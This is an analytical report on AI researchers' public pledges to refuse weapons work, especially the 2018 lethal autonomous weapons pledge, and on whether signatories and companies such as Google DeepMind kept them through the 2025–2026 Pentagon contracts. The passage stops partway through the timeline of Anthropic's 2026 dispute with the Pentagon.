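# Researchers' pledges to refuse harmful AI work, and whether they were kept

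## What a refusal pledge is and which ones researchers have signed

In July 2018 about 2,400 people, including some of the best-known researchers in artificial intelligence (AI), publicly promised never to help build weapons that choose and kill human targets on their own. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from new technology, organised the pledge. Its president, Max Tegmark, announced it on 18 July at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Stockholm, one of the field's main meetings. Conn (2018), in *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge*, reported that the individuals were in 90 countries and that more than 160 companies and organisations from 36 countries also signed. The signatories included the AI company Google DeepMind and its co-founder Demis Hassabis, the entrepreneur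 Elon Musk, and the researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

Since then, the temptation to break the promise has grown. *The implicated scientist* (Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia, 2026) describes how leading technology companies, which used to keep their military work as quiet as they could, now expand and announce it. Judging whether the signatories kept their word requires first defining a pledge, because AI researchers have signed many public letters, and several of the most famous contain no promises.

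### Pledges, petitions, laws and company policies

A refusal pledge is a public promise by a person or organisation not to do or support a named kind of work. The 2018 text is a refusal pledge because of a single clause on lethal autonomous weapons, in which the signatories say they "will neither participate in nor support" developing, making, trading or using them. A lethal autonomous weapon selects and engages human targets without human intervention. Conn's press release excluded the drones then in use, which people controlled, and systems that only defend against other weapons.

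A petition is a signed request that someone else act, and it commits the signer to nothing. The AI field's two earlier letters on autonomous weapons were both petitions. Russell and Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, announced the first in Buenos Aires in July 2015. Tegmark (2015) reported in *Open letter on AI weapons* that its signatories at launch included over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 other people. They argued in the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) that such weapons, unlike nuclear ones, need no costly or rare materials, so they would become cheap and spread everywhere once any major power pressed ahead. They called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. About their own work, they said only that most AI researchers "have no interest in building AI weapons". This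 was a statement of preference, so a signatory who later worked on such a weapon would have broken no promise.

The 2017 letter is more telling because many of its signatories still ran their firms and could have promised a great deal. They were 116 founders of AI and robotics companies from 26 countries, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Killer robots* (2017). In the Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017), they acknowledged that others might repurpose their technology for weapons and offered their engineers' advice to the diplomats. They then implored the states in that convention, a treaty on weapons such as blinding lasers, to find a way to protect everyone. They did not name any product they would refuse to build or any customer they would turn away. Their request was also mild. Fortune (2017) noted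 that the demand for a ban appeared in the accompanying press release, while the letter itself was more cautious.

DSIAC's *Elon Musk, Google DeepMind Founders, and Others Sign Pledge* (2018), an article on the website of a US Defense Department information centre, described the 2018 pledge as the first time that those involved had pledged individually not to develop lethal autonomous weapons. That is right if read narrowly, but four months earlier Walsh, Bengio, Russell and other professors had promised to boycott KAIST, a leading South Korean research university, over a new centre it had opened with an arms company. Refusal in computing goes back at least to 1985, when computer scientists declared in the UC Berkeley CS Division's *Statement on Star Wars* (1985) that they would neither seek nor accept money from the American missile defence programme.

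Fewer people seem willing to sign a promise than a request. The Future of Life Institute's page counters show 34,378 signatures for its 2015 letter and, as of April 2026, 5,218 for its *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018). This comparison overstates the letter's advantage, though, because most of the people who signed the letter at launch were not AI or robotics researchers and had no weapons work to give up.

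A pledge binds only the people who sign it, whereas a call for a law, if it succeeds, also binds people who would never have signed. The 2018 text contains both. Its signatories called on governments to create laws against lethal autonomous weapons, and pledged to restrain themselves because no such laws existed. The pledge can be read as a stopgap. Tegmark argued similarly in February 2026, after the AI company Anthropic refused an ultimatum from the US Department of War (the Pentagon's new name) over limits on military use. In the Future of Life Institute's *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War's ultimatum* (2026), he praised the refusal but argued that basic rights must not depend on "a company's internal policy", and asked lawmakers to write the limits into law.

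A company's policy also differs from a pledge. Managers set it and can change it, and employees follow it as a condition of their jobs. Such policies often contain red lines, which are uses that a company or its staff say they will not permit under any contract. A company gives up its red lines when it accepts any-lawful-use terms, which let a government customer use an AI model for any purpose that the law allows. When an organisation signs a pledge, its promise is in practice a policy and lasts only as long as the people in charge want it to, whereas an individual's promise still applies after a change of job. *About the LAWS Pledge* (Conn, 2018) includes a statement from one signatory company, Lucid, that went well beyond the common text by ruling out the use of its AI for weaponry of any kind.

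### The parts of a pledge

Every refusal pledge has six parts, though its drafters may leave some of them blank:

- who signs
- what act the signer gives up
- what event puts the promise to the test
- what the signer must do when that event comes
- who can see a breach
- what a breach costs

Signers differ in what they can refuse. A physicist can turn down a grant and an engineer can decline a task, but only an organisation can decline a contract. The 2018 pledge had very varied signers, including a British member of parliament and the XPRIZE Foundation, which runs technology competitions.

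A pledge can refuse a narrow act or a broad one. In 1985 American science and engineering faculty pledged "neither to solicit nor accept" money from the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles, which critics called Star Wars. The American Physical Society reproduces the text. That pledge is narrow, since a professor either applied for the grant or did not. A pledge against "supporting" the development of a weapon is broader, because there is no clear limit to what counts as support.

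A physicist who signed a pledge in 1985 faced its test at the next decision about where to apply for research money. Many people who signed in 2018 may never face one, because nobody will ask them to work on a weapon, so their clean record is not evidence that the pledge restrained them. The useful measure is the compliance rate, which is the share of signatories who kept a pledge among those who had occasion to break it and whose conduct outsiders could observe. Suppose that 2,400 people sign, 50 of them are later asked to do the forbidden work, and outsiders can find out what 20 of those 50 did. If 15 of the 20 refused, the compliance rate is 75%.

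At that point, the signer usually only has to abstain. The Never Again pledge of 2016, in which American technology workers refused to help the incoming Trump administration build a registry of Muslims, added further duties, with resignation as a last resort.

Nobody polices any of these promises. In neveragain.tech's *Where to go from here*, the organisers of the Never Again pledge called it "a personal, individual commitment" and described a public signature as an invitation to others to help the signer stay accountable. They verified signatures, but more than 2,500 people signed in one week, and the checking wore the volunteers down until they stopped publishing new names. Tracking what signers did at work for years afterwards would have taken far more labour. The Future of Life Institute's text also has no clause on monitoring or reporting, and the institute was not independent of its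 signatories, because Musk sat on its board (Meyer, 2018, *Top AI Researchers—Including Elon Musk—Pledge to Never, Ever Help Anyone*).

These pledges set no penalty for breaking them. A signatory who breaks one risks only embarrassment, and only if somebody notices. Keeping one can have much worse consequences. The Never Again organisers wrote that people had shown themselves willing to risk their jobs and reputations by signing, and an academic who refuses a sponsor loses the grant. Signatories who change their minds therefore have good reason to do so quietly, so a signatory's silence is poor evidence that they have kept the pledge.

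### Signing across employers

When the staff of one firm protest, its management can grant what they ask. In April 2026 hundreds of AI researchers at Google asked their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to keep the company's AI systems out of classified US defence work, according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). Pichai could have granted that request in one decision. Google staff who campaigned in 2018 against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for drone vision software, were also pressing a single management.

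The signatories of the 2018 pledge included a professor in Montreal, a robot manufacturer and a member of parliament. They had no common employer, so no manager could grant what they wanted, though this also meant that no manager could wear them down or buy them off as a group. The KAIST boycott was an intermediate case. Its signatories worked at universities around the world, but the *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST* (2018) was addressed to one person, and they promised to end the boycott once he gave assurances that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control.

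The other difficulty is that someone who did not sign, at the same firm or another, can do the refused work. Even if a protest inside one company succeeds, a competitor can take up the work. Signing across employers partly addresses this, since every signature at a rival removes a possible replacement, but it takes many signatures. Suppose a project needs 10 specialists and only 100 exist. If 60 sign and keep their word, the remaining 40 are still four times as many as the project needs. Refusal alone stops the project only if more than 90 refuse.

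That arithmetic applies only if the purpose of refusing is to withhold labour. The Star Wars signatories also wanted to withhold prestige. They argued that researchers who took the money would lend their universities' names to a dubious programme just when its backers wanted prestigious institutions involved to win over Congress. David Mermin, a Cornell physicist quoted in Physics Today in July 1985, thought that every application for funds carried an implicit scientific endorsement. A replacement from a less eminent department can do the research but cannot supply the same endorsement, so a pledge with this aim might do some good even if the work continues.

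In 2026, staff of competing AI companies faced the replacement problem directly. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was negotiating with Google and OpenAI while Anthropic held to two red lines, against domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Google and OpenAI employees responded with an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". The letter is a petition, despite its defiant title. In the passage that The Decoder quotes, the employees "hope our leaders will put aside their differences" and keep refusing the Pentagon's demands, but they do not pledge to refuse anything themselves. Some staff of rival firms also signed an amicus brief, a court filing by outsiders to a case who want to inform or sway the judge. Fortune (2026) noted that they signed in a personal capacity.

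A second joint letter, "Pacing the Frontier", followed in July. In it, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow AI development if that becomes necessary. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) explains that they turned to a government because a company that slowed down alone would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals. This letter is also a petition, and it had some support from the employers. Anthropic's chief executive signed it, and OpenAI helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

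### The cases side by side

The four refusal pledges began in different ways. David Wright and Lisbeth Gronlund began circulating the Star Wars pledge among Cornell faculty in mid-June 1985, and ran the campaign with physicists at the University of Illinois. According to the ACLU, Leigh Honeywell, then a security manager at the software company Slack, drafted the Never Again pledge with other organisers after consulting civil society groups. Walsh was the contact for the KAIST boycott, which *Artificial intelligence researchers boycott South Korean university* (Cuthbertson, 2018) covered in April 2018. He then helped to organise the pledge of that July.

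| Year | Text | Signers | Act they refused | Signatures | Count from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Star Wars pledge | US science and engineering faculty, graduate students | Seeking or accepting SDI money | 6,500 by May 1986 | Physics Today |
| 2016 | Never Again pledge | US technology workers | Building government databases that target people by race, religion or national origin | About 60 on release, nearly 3,000 at closing | ACLU |
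| 2018 (March) | KAIST boycott | AI and robotics professors | Any collaboration with KAIST | 57 | Cuthbertson |
| 2018 (July) | Pledge on lethal autonomous weapons | Individuals, companies and other organisations | Taking part in or supporting the development, manufacture, trade or use of these weapons | 2,400 individuals and over 160 organisations at launch | Conn |
| 2026 (February) | "We Will Not Be Divided" | Google and OpenAI staff | None (petition to company leaders) | Nearly 900 by 10 March | Fortune |
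| 2026 (July) | "Pacing the Frontier" | Staff of rival AI companies | None (petition to the US government) | More than 1,200 by 29 July | Nolan |

Only the organisers of the Star Wars pledge reported what share of a workforce had signed, which matters more than the raw number for judging whether those who refuse can be replaced. By their count, the signatories included 57% of the faculty in the country's top 20 physics departments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists' 'Star Wars' Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program*. John Kogut, the Illinois physicist who helped lead the drive, later put the total at nearly 7,000 signatories in more than 110 departments in *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program*. There is no such percentage for the 2018 pledge. The Stockholm conference draws over 5,000 AI researchers, according to Conn's press release. That is more than twice the number of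 individuals who had signed at launch, and not all the signatories were researchers.

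## What the wording of each pledge commits a signer to do

A loosely worded pledge can require very little of its signers, even if most of a profession signs it. The three pledges with the most signatures, from 1985, 2016 and 2018, differ widely in what they rule out and in how easily an outsider could detect a violation.

| | Star Wars pledge (1985) | Never Again pledge (2016) | Pledge on lethal autonomous weapons (2018) |
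|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as a breach | Applying for SDI money or taking it | Helping to create a database for the US government to target people by race, religion or national origin; neglecting the duties to object, speak out or resign | Taking part in or supporting the development, manufacture, trade or use of these weapons |
| Does the signer control the act? | Professors do; students may depend on an adviser's grant | Over their own work, yes | Over their own work, yes; over what an employer sells, rarely |
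| Could an outsider see a breach? | Often, if the money arrives | Rarely, unless the project becomes public | Rarely, because much weapons work is secret |
| What if the employer takes the work? | No instruction | Object, then speak out; resign if forced to take part | No instruction |

### A refusal of money

Under the Star Wars pledge, whether a signer could accept a project depended on who paid for it. Kogut described the pledge as a promise to take no funding from the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization, the Pentagon office in charge of SDI. A physicist could check a proposal against the promise by reading the sponsor's name, without having to decide whether a particular laser was a weapon. But the promise fit poorly with the worry behind it. A signer could not use SDI money for a harmless study of crystals, yet could develop powerful lasers for the Air Force, even if the missile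 shield's designers later used the results.

A signatory would break the pledge just by applying for funds, because the text that the APS reproduces rules out soliciting them as well as accepting them. The strict wording suited a campaign that also aimed to withhold prestige, because even a failed application shows willingness to take part.

Professors had nearly complete control over whether they kept the pledge. A university statement that Physics Today printed in July 1985 attributed SDI research on campus to a tradition of faculty-initiated projects. Graduate students had less freedom, because an adviser's SDI grant might pay their salaries. Outsiders could see many breaches because scientific papers normally name their sponsors, but a rejected application leaves hardly any public trace.

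The signatories promised nothing about their universities, so they could keep the pledge by staying out of SDI contracts themselves, whatever their colleagues did. Some opponents of SDI at Cornell had first wanted to ban the work from campus. Joseph Ballantyne, the university's vice-president for research, told Physics Today that he believed they dropped the idea because a ban would be an administrative nightmare and a dangerous precedent. Cornell's head of electrical engineering estimated that between a fifth and a quarter of the faculty had shown some interest in SDI contracts.

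### Duties inside the company

The Never Again pledge commits signers to a list of specific acts. The central one is refusing to help build government databases for targeting people. The organisers explained in neveragain.tech's *About the pledge organizers* that they listed specific acts because empty gestures can stop people from taking real action.

A breach therefore depends on the purpose of a database, which the engineer building it may not know. Suppose an advertising company records its customers' religion and an agency later buys the records. Nobody created that database for the government, so the refusal does not clearly cover it. The full text from neveragain.tech addresses part of this gap with a second group of duties. Signatories also promise to press their employers to collect less data that would make ethnic or religious targeting easier, to destroy high-risk datasets and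 their backups, and to demand proper legal process before handing over user data. These duties apply to ordinary commercial products, even before any official makes a request.

Signatories who discover a misuse of data must first work with colleagues and managers to correct it. If that fails, they promise to speak out publicly and engage in "responsible whistleblowing" without endangering users. Those with enough authority must use every available legal defence to stop the practice, while those without it promise to resign "rather than comply" if their organisation forces them to take part.

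The pledge requires signers to resign only if they are ordered to take part. If an engineer's colleagues are building a registry without the engineer's help, the engineer has to protest, eventually in public, but can stay in the job.

All these steps apply only to misuse "that we consider illegal or unethical", which is the weakest phrase in the pledge. Each signatory decides what qualifies, so two people at one firm could disagree about the same contract and both keep their word. In the opening paragraph, signatories also refuse to "facilitate mass deportations", but the list of commitments does not repeat this. A signatory who maintained a cloud service for an immigration agency could argue that only the list is binding, and a critic could reply that "we refuse" is a promise wherever it appears.

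Outsiders would seldom learn that someone had turned down a task or argued with a manager, but they could see whether someone had protested publicly. If a registry were discovered and a signatory who had known about it had not spoken out, that silence would be evidence of a breach.

### Four activities and no instructions

The wording of the 2018 pledge has not changed since its launch. Gizmodo's *Thousands of Top AI Experts Vow to Never Build Lethal Autonomous Weapons* printed the full text that week, and it matches the version on the institute's website. The pledge names four activities that cover a weapon's whole life, so a signatory who sold or operated a lethal autonomous weapon would break it, just as one who designed the weapon would.

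The signatories did not give up all military work. In an opening paragraph about military systems, they called for a distinction between "acceptable and unacceptable uses of AI". The Future of Life Institute's list of signatories includes one person who gives the US Defense Department as an affiliation and another who is a defence contractor, and neither tie in itself breaks the pledge.

The pledge has no end date. A signatory who saw it as a stopgap might argue that a treaty would release them, but no such treaty exists yet. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported in November that opposition from the US, Russia and other big arms producers had led to a watered-down agreement, which left open whether any future measures would be legally binding.

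It is harder to establish what a signer controls than it was in 1985. An engineer can decline to write targeting software but usually has no say over which contracts the sales department signs. Organisations can have the same difficulty. Google DeepMind signed but its parent company, Google, did not, so DeepMind can refuse weapons projects while Google sells what DeepMind has built. The text includes no advice for either case and no duty to object, speak out or leave.

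### Autonomy and human control

The 2018 text briefly describes lethal autonomous weapons as weapons "selecting and engaging targets without human intervention", but has no definition section. The exceptions for drones under human control and for purely defensive systems appear only in Conn's press release, and a person can sign on the website without reading that release.

Governments and scholars have argued for years about the definition of autonomous weapons. *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022) compared official definitions from states and from bodies such as NATO and the Red Cross, and found that they focus on different aspects of the weapons and so lead to different ethical and legal approaches. According to *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), no definition is universally accepted. The most cited one comes from a US Defense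 Department directive and covers a system that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) reports that a UN group of government experts agreed in 2026 on a definition that largely follows the American one but adds that the engagement results in loss of life.

Both of those definitions depend on what a weapon can do. The definition in Conn's press release depends on how people use it, because a weapon counts when no person makes the final decision to authorise lethal force. An engineer might build a drone with one mode in which an operator approves every strike and another in which it attacks unaided. Building it breaks the pledge under the capability definitions, but under the press release's definition nobody breaks the pledge until a soldier selects the second mode, and by then the engineer has no influence over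 the matter.

A weapon can also be autonomous in only some of its functions. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) separates four: mobility, navigation, targeting and triggering. Some precision-guided munitions move and trigger themselves, but people choose their targets. The Samsung SGR-1 sentry gun finds targets automatically with motion detectors, but its trigger is not autonomous. The pledge's wording covers only weapons that both select and engage targets autonomously, so it excludes the gun. A signatory could write all of the gun's targeting software without breaking the pledge, and a colleague who had never signed could later automate the trigger.

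The harder dispute is over how much a human has to do. Some armies use software that proposes people to attack, and an officer approves each one. *Algorithmic Targeting in the Iranian–Israeli Confrontation* puts Lavender, one such system, outside the category of autonomous weapons because a human authorises the strike. The same paper describes meaningful human control as an informed and deliberate choice, made with enough time and data for real judgment. By that description, an officer who approves a name after a few seconds has intervened but has hardly exercised meaningful control.

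The 2018 drafters did not use the phrase "meaningful human control", although it was in the 2015 petition and in the letter to KAIST. The pledge, read literally, therefore does not cover a weapon if a person approves its use, even hurriedly. Yet the signatories also agreed that people should never delegate the decision to kill to a machine, and an officer who approves everything has in effect delegated it. Adding "meaningful human control" would have helped only a little. *Meaningful human command* (2023) calls the term contentious and asks whether anyone can have such control over very fast actions. It explores instructions that a commander sets before deployment, which some signatories might accept as human intervention and others would not.

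### How far "support" reaches

These disputes concern people who know they are working on a weapon. Most AI researchers work on general-purpose models, and for them the word that is difficult to interpret is "support".

Suppose a researcher signed in 2018 and now improves how such a model interprets images and plans long tasks. Her work does not concern weapons. Her employer then sells the model to a defence ministry for any lawful use on classified networks that the company cannot inspect. She reads about the contract in the news and continues her work.

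This is close to what happened at Google in April 2026. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* described a contract that allowed any lawful government purpose, barred autonomous weapons that lack human oversight, and gave Google no power to veto lawful uses. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms, so signatories across the industry face this question in practice.

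On the narrow reading, only work directed at a weapon counts, and the researcher has kept her promise. She would break it by joining a team that adapted the model to choose targets. The wording is some evidence for this reading, because the signatories refused to support the development, manufacture, trade or use of the weapons, and an army also uses AI for other work, such as translating documents and scheduling repairs. The way the organisers presented the pledge is further evidence. Conn's headline described it as a promise "Not to Develop" the weapons, and many people who signed that summer probably understood it that way.

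The best argument for the narrow reading, though, is that it limits the promise. If improving a general model counts as support, then perhaps designing the chips it runs on, or teaching the engineers who built it, does too. A professor whose published method ends up in a weapon cannot take the method back. Few people would knowingly have signed a promise they could break by publishing a paper, so it seems unfair to hold them to one.

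On the broad reading, a signatory also breaks the pledge by knowingly supplying those who make or use the weapons. The word "knowingly" makes the pledge's limits much easier to set. The professor did not break it, because the professor did not know where the method would go, and neither did the researcher in her own work before the contract. She breaks it once she learns of the sale and continues. The broad reading also gives "support" a distinct meaning. The signatories had already promised not to "participate in" development, so if "support" meant only hands-on weapons work, it would add almost nothing.

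Alex Turner, a research scientist who resigned from Google DeepMind over the Pentagon contract, makes the fullest case for this reading in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026). He rejects the defence that failing to prohibit autonomous weapons in a contract is different from actively supporting them, writing that "a blindfold does not absolve responsibility". He argues that the company is trying to supply the best AI it can to a military that wants such weapons, that it has signed away the ability to restrict their use, and that the employee has chosen to stay and keep building. He concludes that a signatory in that position should explain publicly how staying fits the pledge, renounce the pledge and give reasons, or quit. The 2018 text states none of these duties, which Turner derives from the word "support" and from his view of what honesty requires.

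His argument is strong against a company, which could have insisted on an enforceable limit but accepted a contract without one, and weaker against the researcher, who negotiated nothing and can stop supplying the customer only by changing jobs. The broad reading also seems to require her to know more than she does. She knows that the ministry may put the model in a weapon, but on a classified network she may never find out whether it has. Whether she kept her promise under the broad reading also depends on the contract's terms. If they really kept the model out of lethal autonomous weapons, she would have kept her promise on either reading. Turner regards the restrictions in Google's contract as non-binding because they are worded as things the customer "should not" do.

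Lucy Suchman, a Lancaster University professor who signed the pledge, offered a reading between these two at the launch. Common Dreams (2018) reported that she took the pledge to mean keeping track of how others later used her work, speaking out against its use in weapons and refusing to contribute directly to a weapon. This seems the most workable of the three readings, because a researcher could do all of it without leaving her job. But it is Suchman's own interpretation, and signing the common text did not commit anyone to it. Anyone counting how many signatories kept the pledge has to choose a reading first, and for staff at companies with any-lawful-use contracts, that choice may determine whether they count as having kept it.

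### Signing and withdrawing

On the pledge's page, the Future of Life Institute invites visitors to "express your support" by adding their names. That wording suits a petition better than a promise about one's future work, and some people may have signed without noticing the difference.

In its notes on open letters, the Future of Life Institute describes email verification, filters for spam and duplicates, and a staff review. It labels people "verified" only if it has contacted them directly or they have declared their signature in public. These steps catch many false names, but they do not establish that a person works in AI or could face the choice the pledge describes. The individuals on the list include a barista, a dentist and a school bus driver, and some entries give only a first name and an occupation. Among the organisations, the companies Neuron Soundware and Rushboard Technologies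 each appear twice, and another entry reads only "founder". The number of signatories whose conduct could test the pledge is therefore well below the 5,218 on the counter.

False names have also appeared on another of the institute's letters. Its 2023 call for a pause in giant AI experiments briefly listed Bill Gates and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, near the top. Pirate Wires' *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* reports that Anthony Aguirre, an officer of the institute, said both signatures were fake.

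The Never Again organisers were stricter about identity. People signed by submitting a file with their name and affiliation through GitHub, a site for sharing code, or by emailing neveragain.tech with proof of who they were, such as a LinkedIn profile. The 1985 organisers could compare signatures with a department's staff list, so they knew that 53 of the 73 physics faculty at Illinois had signed by the end of September.

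The 2018 pledge's page has a contact line for questions but no procedure for withdrawing, so a signatory who wanted to leave would presumably have to write to the institute. Because the list has no dates and no record of departures, the name would disappear, and later readers could not tell whether the person had left before or after accepting the work the pledge forbids. By contrast, the Leiden Declaration's *Withdraw Signature* page lets people remove their names by repeating the identity check they used to sign, and has a separate form for reporting impersonation.

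## What employers and governments did after the 2018 pledge

Google DeepMind is the easiest to follow of the organisations that signed in 2018, because reporters cover its parent company's military contracts and its own staff publish their objections. But it is an awkward test of whether signatories kept the pledge, because managers at Google, which had not signed, made most of the important decisions.

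Google bought the London company DeepMind in 2014, four years before the pledge. DeepMind's founders reportedly secured a condition that Google would not use their technology for military purposes. This was much broader than the pledge, which covered only one kind of weapon. The text of the agreement is not public. When an interviewer later asked Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, about the condition, he defended the company's change of course and did not dispute that the condition had existed.

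### Google's 2018 principles

The 2018 pledge probably did not prompt Google's best-known limit on weapons work, which the company had adopted earlier that summer.

| Date in 2018 | Event |
|---|---|
| Early April | News breaks that more than 3,000 Google employees have asked Pichai to pull out of Project Maven |
| 1 June | Google's managers tell staff that the company will not renew the Maven contract |
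| 6 June | Date on the pledge's web page |
| 7 June | Pichai publishes Google's AI principles |
| 18 July | Tegmark announces the pledge and its signatories |
| October | Google drops out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion |

The staff protest over Maven began about two months before the date on the pledge's page, and Google had already given in to it by that date. AFP's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) also traced the principles to the backlash over Maven. The protest is enough to explain the principles without the pledge. There is a small chance that the pledge had some influence before the date on its page, since the Future of Life Institute may have shown a draft to people at DeepMind in the spring, and some of them may have argued for similar limits inside Google, but there is no public evidence that this happened.

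Google's policy may have influenced DeepMind's decision to sign the pledge, rather than the reverse. By July, Google had publicly ruled out building weapons, so DeepMind could sign without giving up any business that its parent still wanted.

Pichai said in the principles that Google would not design or deploy AI for weapons whose main purpose is to injure people, or for surveillance that violates international norms. The weapons promise was broader than the pledge because it also covered weapons that a person controls, and it applied to all of Google. The principles seem to have contributed to Google's withdrawal from the cloud contract in October 2018. Google did not cite the pledge, but said that it could not be sure the work would fit its AI principles and that parts of the job required government certifications it did not hold. Because Google gave both reasons, it is hard to know how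 much the principles mattered.

### The removal of the weapons clause

On 4 February 2025, two weeks after President Trump's second inauguration, Google published new principles without the promises on weapons and surveillance. In a blog post about the new version, Hassabis and James Manyika, a Google senior vice-president, wrote that democracies should lead in developing AI, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security". AFP noted that the post did not mention the dropped promises.

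Hassabis gave fuller reasons a few days later, in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI*. He said that large language models had become a commodity that many companies and countries could supply, and that Western democratic values were under threat. He added that he still opposed lethal autonomous weapons, though "some countries are building them". He said the company considers whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh the risk of harm.

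The first of those reasons is that Google's refusal makes little difference if anyone can supply a capable model. That is a fair point about ordinary models, but it fits poorly with the Pentagon's later eagerness to sign up the few companies building the most advanced ones.

The new test also requires staff to know more than the old rule did. They could apply a ban on weapons by asking what a product was for, but to weigh benefits against harms they have to know how the customer will use it, and a military customer on a classified network may not tell them.

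DeepMind did not break the pledge when Google changed its principles, because it had never promised to keep its parent's policy. But the pledge did nothing to stop the change. It still applied to DeepMind, but it covered a much smaller class of weapons than the clause Google had removed, and it did not limit what Google's sales staff could offer.

### The drone-swarm contest

Eleven months later, the Pentagon offered AI companies a project much closer to what the pledge describes. On 13 January 2026 its Defense Innovation Unit, which buys technology from commercial firms, opened a contest with up to $100 million in awards. The unit wanted an "orchestrator", software that turns a commander's spoken or typed orders into instructions for a fleet of unmanned vehicles (DIU, 2026). It ran the contest with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a part of US Special Operations Command.

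Each drone now usually needs at least one trained person to steer it. With orchestrator software, one service member without special training could command a group. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026) gave examples of orders from the guidance for entrants, such as to hold position and save battery unless a threat crosses a certain line. The software has to turn such an order into a plan for several kinds of vehicle and revise the plan as new information arrives.

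The Pentagon planned sprints over six months. Companies could enter only before the first sprint, and any that failed one were eliminated. Those that succeeded could go straight into further contracts. The early stages concerned software, while later ones called for "target-related awareness and sharing" and then "launch to termination", according to UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*, which reprinted a Bloomberg report.

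Whether this amounts to developing a lethal autonomous weapon depends on what the human still does in those last stages. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs the warfare group, said at the launch that the human, as "the ethical decision maker", must always understand what the system is doing and why. However, the guidance also required software that works with an intermittent connection to the operator and might eventually have to run with no link to the cloud. If a deployed swarm loses contact and breaks off its mission, a person has kept control, but if it goes on to pick out and strike targets, it matches the pledge's wording almost exactly.

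A separate Pentagon experiment that January shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether a weapon falls under the pledge. A lead drone and three expendable drones hit three simulated tanks within seconds. The narrator of the official video said that the lead drone would identify what to hit. Auterion, the contractor whose software ran the swarm, told Breaking Defense that a human operator had designated the targets and left the details to the AI. The pledge's definition covers the swarm as the narrator described it, but not as Auterion did.

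Elon Musk had signed the pledge as an individual. Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026) reported on 16 February that two companies he led, SpaceX and its AI subsidiary xAI, had entered the contest. The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* added that they were reportedly collaborating on the entire project, which would include the stages involving targets. SpaceX had long been a defence contractor, but its earlier work was on rockets and satellites.

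OpenAI took a smaller part. It partnered with two defence companies that the Pentagon had selected, and its technology would only translate commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026). Other companies would handle the flying, the weapons and the targeting. Some defence officials favoured limiting generative AI to this kind of role because they were uneasy about letting it control how drones behave. A signatory could do OpenAI's share of the work under the narrow reading of "support", but under the broad reading that work would breach the pledge if the finished swarm chose its own targets, since the voice interface is part of the product.

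Anthropic applied too, in the middle of its dispute with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons. The company judged that its proposal did not cross its red lines. The Pentagon did not select the proposal. Anthropic's red line on autonomous weapons evidently allowed some work on drone swarms, though a strict reader of the 2018 pledge might not have applied.

Google was among the successful applicants, but on 11 February it told the government that it would take no further part. The official reason was a lack of "resourcing". Records reviewed by Bloomberg also referred to an internal ethics review before the decision, and some of the Google employees on the project were disappointed. Although Google had already entered the contest, a spokesperson said that it had "decided not to pursue a bid" so that it could focus on areas where its models are most effective. The spokesperson did not address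 questions about the review.

Google's withdrawal from the Pentagon's drone swarm contest is the one decision in its recent record that a company bound by the pledge would clearly have made. It came 15 days before staff at Google and OpenAI published "We Will Not Be Divided", so that letter cannot have caused it. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) does not connect it to the pledge either. DeepMind's commitment may have come up in the ethics review, but Google has not published the review. Google did not publicize the withdrawal, so it could not have encouraged competitors to refuse as well before Bloomberg reported it on 28 April.

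No winner of the contest has been announced. On 19 November, long after the planned six months had passed, the department said the programme had advanced and that it would publish the results on completion, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026).

### Anthropic's refusal

The most expensive refusal of 2026 came from Anthropic, which was founded in 2021 and so could not have signed the pledge when it launched in 2018. Anthropic had sold its Claude models to the Pentagon under a contract in which the Pentagon agreed not to use them for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans".

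In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, directed his department to put any-lawful-use terms into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) sets out what followed, from a later court opinion:

- On 24 February, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until 27 February to accept the new terms.
- On 26 February, Anthropic refused.
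- On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that the use of Claude in the department's systems was a "significant supply chain risk".
- On 6 March, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days at most.

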